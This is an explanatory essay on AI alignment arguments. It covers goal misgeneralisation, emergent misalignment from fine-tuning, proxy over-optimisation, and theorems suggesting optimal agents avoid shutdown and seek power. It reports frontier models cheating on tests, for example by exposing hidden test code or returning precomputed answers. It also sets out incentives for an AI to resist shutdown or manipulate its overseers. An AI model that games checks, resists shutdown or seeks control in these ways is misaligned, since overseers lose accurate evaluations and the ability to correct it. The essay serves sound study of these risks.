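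The view that moral judgements necessarily motivate is a form of moral internalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41% toward internalism. If these views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks the true figure is probably lower because realists are especially likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

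Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect anyone from a misaligned AI. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice but feel no motivation to follow it. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements, because on their view a genuine judgement would motivate her. They would have to say the same of an AI that writes "killing is wrong" and then kills, but denying that its judgement is genuine would not make it less dangerous. An agent can therefore predict and explain what people value without valuing it too.

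The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more practical objection. He suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the world depend on each other, citing evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Systems that become generally intelligent might then usually become morally sensitive too. Dung replies that this concerns moral ability, not motivation. His reply supports the claim that an intelligent agent could have bad goals, but not that one is likely to, because the same training could produce both the ability and the motivation. Only evidence from trained systems can show whether training does produce both.

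Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the suggestion that an AI's goals could converge, after reflection, on one of several stable sets of goals. Developers would then have to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good set. Acting on the moral truth might also be bad for people. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters, which would give a perfectly moral AI reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

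### How training can produce the wrong goal

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, even one as trivial as a video-game score. He leaves open whether the same holds for the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

A mismatch can arise even when developers reward the right thing. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, then pursues it competently in new circumstances. This can happen because different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Suppose the furniture maker rewards the purchasing system for profit, but in the training examples lower purchase prices always led to higher profits. A system that pursues low prices would then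 receive the same rewards as one that pursues profit.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one of their games, an agent moved through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so it made sense to collect every key.

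The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests. It went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying. It could still find its way around and open chests, so its skills had carried over to the new mazes. But it now treated keys as if they were valuable in themselves, though they had only been useful for opening chests.

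This was a small system in a simple game, and training it in some mazes with spare keys would presumably have helped. But developers would have to anticipate which differences between training and later use will matter, and that is much harder for a system that works in the wider world. A more intelligent agent might well work out what its developers intended, but it would still need a reason to care about those intentions.

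### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can use language models to test how far conduct can vary independently of ability. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect "emergent misalignment".

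Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley's team used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational material. Flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent reason for writing the code seems to have mattered.

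Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. They found a "toxic persona" pattern of activity inside GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

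If good conduct and ability depended closely on each other, such a broad change in conduct should also have damaged the models' abilities. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked this by fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside each model's new training. If a model misbehaved at a rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift was

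$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, is a shift of 0.5, or half the possible increase. The capability tests consisted of science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following tasks. The last two columns of the table give changes in percentage points, and every figure is an average over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift toward misalignment | Capability | Share of coherent answers |
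|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Scores on the capability tests hardly changed in six of the eight models, and four of those six became clearly more misaligned. But their open-ended answers got worse by a larger amount. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers when they measured misalignment, so rambling did not count as bad behaviour, but a model that rambles more often has lost some ability that the capability tests did not detect. Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched.

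Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a larger separation in *Knowingly Wrong*, where they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers. After training on mild errors in mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst errors, and it lost little general capability. When writing freely, the model repeated the kind of errors it had learned, but it still favoured the true answers in multiple-choice tests. Like Dung's professor, it did not act on knowledge it still had, though this was knowledge of facts, not values.

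The result also depends on the training data. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, while fine-tuning on answers written in a malicious character barely changed them.

More capable models do not seem less susceptible to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code in only 2 of 12 open models, but both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Across all the models they tested, susceptibility rose with size (correlation 0.67). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that alignment declined in all four of the large models it covers. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, though their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Their two newest models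 were the least affected, and size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Good behaviour beforehand did not protect models either, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

Developers can often prevent or reverse the change. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided most of the problem. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cautions that this kind of misalignment is sensitive to small details of the training data, and attributes much of one rapid recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. Apparent recovery can also be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers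 when their instructions mentioned coding.

Answers to a researcher's questions are weaker evidence of an agent's goals than choices with real consequences would be. But these experiments still support the engineering claim, because ordinary training methods changed the models' conduct in ways that the training examples don't obviously call for. A model that learned only the task would write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. Bad traits tend to appear together, which might help developers if good conduct also spreads from a few examples. But this tendency also makes flaws in the data harder to catch. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried a safety filter on their single-fact datasets, some of which made models misaligned. It flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any dataset, because nothing in the text looked harmful.

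## Why might a small error in a goal matter more as capability grows?

One premise of the argument that misaligned goals are dangerous is that if training leaves an AI system with a goal slightly different from the intended one, people will suffer once the system is capable enough. This isn't obvious, but it could happen without hostility or any wish for power, because the system uses up something people value that its goal leaves out.

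Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, describe a household robot that makes dinner. It correctly works out that the family's pet is nutritious, but its goal doesn't include the family's affection for the animal, so it cooks the pet. Sarma and Hay argue that greater capability magnifies the consequences of such slight deviations from human values. But an agent that is better at pursuing a slightly wrong goal might also produce more of what people want. A small example shows when each happens.

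### Timber and food

Suppose the people of a valley have 100 hectares of land, on which they can grow timber or food. If they use $a$ hectares for timber and $b$ for food, the value to them is

$$\ln a + \ln b, \qquad \text{where } a + b \le 100.$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra hectare of a crop adds less value than the one before, and no amount of timber can make up for having no food. At first the valley has 16 hectares of each crop, and the other 68 lie idle. The people put an AI system in charge of the land and reward it for timber alone.

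A weak agent can only plant trees on the idle land. This leaves the valley with 84 hectares of timber and 16 of food, and raises the value to its people from 5.5 to 7.2. A stronger agent also turns farms into forest, perhaps by persuading farmers to sell. It reaches 99 hectares of timber and 1 of food, which is worth 4.6, below the starting value. An even stronger agent that left a hundredth of a hectare for food would bring the value down to about zero, and the value could fall without limit as the land left for food shrank further.

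The reward was equally wrong throughout, but it did no harm while the agent could get more timber from idle land. It started to do harm when more timber meant less food.

The harm from a small error in a goal depends on whether people can replace what they lose. Suppose the second crop is flowers, which people enjoy but can do without, and the value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$.

| Timber, other crop (hectares) | Value if the other crop is food | Value if it is flowers |
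|---|---|---|
| 16, 16 (start) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 84, 16 (weak agent) | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| 50, 50 (best for people) | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 99, 1 (stronger agent) | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| 100, 0 (the extreme) | Falls without limit | 10.0 |

The strongest possible agent removes every flower, yet people are still better off than they were at the start. A weaker agent would have left them better off still.

The harm also depends on the kind of error. In this example, greater capability makes it dangerous to leave food out of the goal, as rewarding timber alone does, but not to misjudge slightly how much food matters relative to timber. If the people had instead rewarded the agent for $\ln a + 0.9 \ln b$, which slightly undervalues food, even a perfect optimiser would choose about 53 hectares of timber and 47 of food. The value to people would be 7.82, the same as the best possible result to two decimal places. Even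 if they gave food only a tenth of its proper weight, the agent would leave 9 hectares for it, and the value would be 6.7.

A slight misjudgement in setting rewards can also be serious when an agent has to pass through an instrumental goal to reach its final one, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes. Suppose the agent earns a reward of $M$ for reaching the final goal and then needs about 100 steps to get there again, so it averages $M/100$ per step. If the designers also reward the instrumental goal with just $M/20$ per step, the agent earns five times as much by staying there and never finishing. A furniture firm would have the same problem if it gave its manager a small daily bonus for holding timber in stock and a large one for each completed order.

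### When does leaving something out guarantee harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the timber result. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A state $s$ lists the level of every attribute, and $U(s)$ is its value to people. Scarcity limits the possible states to those where $C(s) \le 0$. Raising any attribute raises $C$, so an agent eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

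The theorem requires that, for every level of value $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Then, however low a value $u$ one picks, an agent that pushes its reward all the way to the maximum will eventually bring people down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The result holds whatever method the agent uses to optimise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is a proxy that an agent can optimise fully without this guaranteed loss.

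The main step of the proof starts from the state with the highest reward among all possible states worth at least $u$ to people. The agent can still increase its reward by slightly lowering an attribute the reward omits and using the resources this frees to raise one it includes. The new state then has a higher reward than any possible state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$.

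The valley with food meets these conditions if we measure each crop by the logarithm of its area, because the logarithm of the food area has no lower limit. The valley with flowers doesn't meet them, because the flower area can't fall below zero, and people still have a value of 10 when it reaches zero.

Several of the theorem's conditions often fail in practice. No real system pushes its reward to the maximum. Many losses stop at a level people can tolerate. A reward that developers learn from human judgements may also give some weight to most of what people care about, whereas the theorem applies only if the reward leaves out at least one of those things entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that people constantly revise the objectives they give to machines, and the theorem applies only to a fixed objective.

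They showed that revising the reward can solve the problem. When the valley has 84 hectares of timber and 16 of food, one more hectare of timber is worth about 1/84, and one more hectare of food about 1/16. If its people then reward the agent for food, and stop it when the two areas are equal, they get the best possible result. For this to work, the agent must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must leave them able to change its reward. A more capable agent could make the last two requirements harder to meet.

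Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion about any fixed objective that rewards outcomes rather than particular actions. They compare two robots. One is controlled by an untrained neural network and is safe because it is too incompetent to do more than fall over and lie there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward, which might lead it to rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

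Marklund and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information a reward carries about what people want. They argue that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would need impractically many bits of this information. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. "Catastrophe" here means a result that falls below a chosen threshold, set no higher than what people had at the start, so it needn't mean extinction. Their model assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are worth little to people and that the agent optimises perfectly given what it knows.

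### When is it harmless to optimise a proxy?

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied when this is true. They write the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is what people want and $\xi$ is the error. To represent stronger optimisation, they look only at cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, then raise the threshold.

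If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent, then for large $m$ the average value of the goal is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\xi)}\, m,$$

where the variance, $\operatorname{Var}$, measures how widely each quantity is spread. If the goal's variance is three times the error's, about three quarters of any improvement in the score is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". Among the very highest scores, the proxy barely indicates which case is better, since its correlation with the goal falls to zero, but people still get more of what they want as the score rises.

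The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Choosing higher scores then means choosing larger errors, and the goal falls toward its minimum. They call this "strong" Goodhart.

A more capable system can compare more options, so it is more likely to find one that is scored wrongly. Suppose a furniture maker's software scores possible chair designs. Ordinary designs get accurate scores of up to 10, but one design in a million triggers a bug and scores 1,000 even though the chair would collapse. A system that compares 100 designs has a 0.01% chance of finding one of these, so the bug hardly matters. A system that compares ten million is almost certain to find one and choose it. Both systems have the same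 scoring error, which would be easy to miss in testing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's theory doesn't show whether benign or dangerous errors are more common in real proxies, so they call for empirical research to find out.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

The best-known measurements come from language models. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far this training can go before the answers get worse (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

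The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much its probabilities for different answers have changed. They tried two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward. The gold scores followed

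$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors take over, and each method has its own values of both. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

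One result from Gao and colleagues counts against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. But the test was brief and covered only two sizes, and they warned that their formulas might break down for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

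Better proxies delay the decline, but improving them takes a great deal of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is now the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence, equal to $d^2$ in Gao and colleagues' notation. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation risks making things worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so it allows about twice the divergence but only about 41% more gain. Their experiments also used a large model in place of people, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

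Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the role of capability more directly. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulations (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control and the video game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on each reward.

In the traffic simulation, people wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Small agents merged their car onto a busy highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents found that stopping the car before it merged raised the average speed. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

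In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the agents grew larger. In four of those, it fell suddenly because the larger agents switched to a different strategy, so anyone who had tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning. Agents that could take more precise actions or observe more also earned less true reward in some of the simulations.

In the other four cases, true reward did not fall as agents got larger. One version of Riverraid rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game's ordinary score. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so the wrong reward still worked well. The type of error seems to have mattered, as it did in the valley. True reward fell with size in only one of the four cases where the reward included the right things with the wrong weights,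 but in four of the five where it left something out or measured the wrong thing. In another wrong-weight case, it fell with longer training instead. Nine cases chosen by the researchers are too few to establish a pattern.

### Cheating on tests

Current language models can exploit a score in ways that the models of 2022 could not. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted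 hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The time horizon estimated from the raw scores was more than twenty times as long as the one estimated with cheating counted as failure. So exploiting a proxy can also prevent people from finding out how capable a system is, which they need to know to decide how much access to give it.

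*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and OpenAI's GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of one set of these tasks. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7. Cheating therefore doesn't always increase with capability, and a developer can evidently make a model more capable and more honest at the same time.

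### Wouldn't a model that understands people avoid this?

Many of these examples involve simple agents that had no idea what their designers wanted. Language models do have some idea, so one might expect crude errors in their goals to matter less and less. Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, drawing on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They argued in 2023 that language models have a consistently good understanding of morality and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

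Thorstad tests the idea on an example from Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad accepts that developers will sometimes specify rewards badly, but an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned. He argues that nobody has shown that errors will be severe enough for an agent to disregard the fate of humanity. This resembles the distinction in the valley between undervaluing food and ignoring it.

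The objection assumes that a model that understands what people want will act on it. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 often did not. In one task, when told to write a fast program, it planned to find the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and return that. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding explains part of the behaviour.

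Thorstad's question to GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence, because it tested what the model says it would do. METR notes that models also say they would never cheat, and then cheat. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR adds that o3 may have recognised the scenario as artificial and treated the tasks as a game.

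Cheating was also much less common outside a few kinds of task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's main set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks where it could see exactly how the scoring worked.

Clear instructions helped more in experiments by Zhong and colleagues. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report any faulty test, instead of just telling it not to change the tests, cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks. The same change cut o3's rate only to 33%, and a similar change on more realistic tasks cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task back to a person lowered its rate on those tasks to 9%. So a model's understanding can prevent much of the cheating if people anticipate it and describe what to do instead, which is hardest for exploits that no one has thought of yet.

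Training on scores may cause the behaviour more than a lack of understanding does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models that differ mainly in their later training. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tests in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from one family of models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which used small simulated worlds, training directly on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve performance on a hidden safety measure, and sometimes made it worse.

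More recent models still behave this way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models programming problems they had not seen before, in an environment with no answers to find. Nearly every model looked for answers anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then its underlying storage, then the whole file system. Gui attributes this to a shortcut that models learn when their training environments leak answers, and doesn't regard it as a sign of intelligence. If that is right, developers could reduce the problem by fixing the leaks. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so a more capable model might cheat less on today's tasks because it can solve them honestly, but people would presumably then give it harder ones.

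These experiments rebut the claim that understanding is enough, but they don't address Thorstad's point about severity. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because it was easy to spot and the models were open about it. Marklund and colleagues likewise accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. A model that tampers with a test might still refuse to give anyone a tumour, because its training may have penalised harming people far more consistently than tampering with tests.

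## Would an agent with almost any goal seek power over people?

An agent that neglects something people value may still leave them able to correct it. The cost premise also covers a more lasting harm, in which the agent takes control from people because control would help it reach its goal.

The main reason to expect an agent with almost any goal to seek power over people is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom claims that several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The goals he lists are survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

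The furniture maker's purchasing system shows why the list is plausible. Suppose its only final goal is a low price per part. If the owner switches it off, it can no longer negotiate prices. If he gives it a different goal, it will stop pursuing low prices. With more computing power it could compare more suppliers, and with a higher card limit it could get bulk discounts. Most of this would also be true if its goal were fast delivery or durable chairs, so an observer could predict what would be useful to the system without knowing its goal.

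In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that most items on such lists are ways of gaining power. This doesn't settle whether an agent would seek power *over people*.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
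3. A wide range of them would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

In his statement, Bostrom infers directly from the usefulness of power that agents will pursue it. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios are about an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no such goal.

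The argument about AI depends on the catastrophic claim, so it works only if agents would accept human disempowerment in pursuit of their goals. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. An agent might give far too little weight to people losing control, or it might give that loss some weight but value its own goal so much that enough progress would outweigh it. For example, an agent might consider the end of human control as bad as losing a million paperclips, but go ahead because it expects to gain two million.

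Some of the disagreement comes from the word "power". *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three meanings. *Resource control* is command over things that matter to humanity, such as money, oxygen or other people's decisions. *Goal-robust* power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens, like a traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down. *Goal-agnostic* power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, which matters to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants.

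Any agent that plans for a distant goal has reason to seek goal-robust power, but that doesn't always mean seeking control of resources, which is the main danger to people. Levinstein and Rushing note that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would refuse to be president of the United States. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi needs computer chips. It could try to seize the factories that make them, but it might be safer living alongside a healthy economy that makes chips, improves them and recovers from disasters. Taking over could still be its best plan if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed huge amounts of a material that they also need. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% probability that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

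### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a mathematical result that did not depend on examples like these. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has finite sets of states and actions, and the current state and chosen action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

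They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

- $s$ is the state the agent is in.
- $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now.
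- $R$ is a reward function, and $R(s)$ is the reward it gives to the current state. The formula subtracts this because the agent can't change where it already is.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total of discounted reward that an agent could expect to collect from $s$ if it chose perfectly.
- $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.
- $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ converts the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

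Suppose the furniture maker wants to retire his purchasing system. If the system lets him, it enters an "off" state and stays there. If it stops him, it can settle permanently into any of $k$ other states, such as buying for this firm, buying for a competitor or trading timber on its own account. Suppose also that the reward for each of the $k+1$ final states is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the system is so far-sighted ($\gamma$ close to 1) that only its final state matters.

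The system will then head for whichever final state has the highest reward. Each has the same chance of being the best, $1/(k+1)$, so the probability that the system does better by staying on is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With two states available outside "off", this is 67%. With nine it is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. The POWER of the "off" state is 0.5, the average of one random number. The POWER of staying on is the average of the highest of $k$ random numbers, which for this distribution is also $k/(k+1)$.

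This argument requires a far-sighted system. A system that cared only about the next state would compare two random rewards, one for "off" and one for the first state after staying on, and would prefer each half the time.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward, so their theorems don't require independent random rewards. Suppose there are three final states, and the reward is 1 for "off" and 0 for the other two. A system with this reward function would let its owner switch it off. But shuffling can move the 1 to any of the three states, and in two of the three versions the system does better by staying on.

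In general, if one set of options contains a copy of another (the same options under different labels) and some further technical conditions hold, then for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Since "off" is a single state with no way out, Turner and colleagues conclude that far-sighted optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. Their example is Pac-Man with the same rules but a different reward function in place of the score. Most such reward functions still make it better not to die immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes.

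It isn't true by definition that most goals favor moving to the most powerful position. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a move that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is best for only a third of reward functions, while a move that leads to a POWER of 2/3 is best for the rest.

The theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world whose state they can see. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a much broader class of decision-makers. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

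### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem supports the wrong part of the argument. Avoiding shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. To fill this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They admit they don't yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower others. An agent that wanted to save whales or benefit humanity would also seek to be well placed to achieve its goal.

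One agent can sometimes gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's choice of toppings, so each of them has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power at least partly reduces another's. The off switch is a clear case, because the owner can't keep the power to retire the purchasing system if the system has the power to stop him. Resisting shutdown therefore takes some control from people, but much less than taking control of everything they depend on, so the theorem doesn't establish Thorstad's catastrophic claim.

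Clark tries to go further without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. Suppose an agent needs to keep running to achieve its goal, and people will stop it first with probability $q$. If an agent that is stopped achieves nothing, people's ability to intervene reduces what it can expect to achieve by a fraction $q$, so anything that lowers $q$ is useful to it, whatever its goal.

But an agent can lower $q$ in several ways. It could remove the people who might stop it, influence them, make itself indispensable or do what they want. For a purchasing system with a satisfied owner, doing what the owner wants is probably easiest. Clark accepts that the choice depends on how hard each method is, and that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size.

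He also argues that good values wouldn't completely remove the incentive. An agent that correctly valued everyone's welfare wouldn't kill people, but it might manipulate the few who could switch it off, since their welfare would be a tiny part of the total. Clark makes an exception for agents that are uncertain about their goals and regard human intervention as useful correction, since they may prefer to let people overrule them.

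### Counting sheep in Dreamland

The theorem depends on "off" being one state among many. Thorstad shows that this is easy to change by replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

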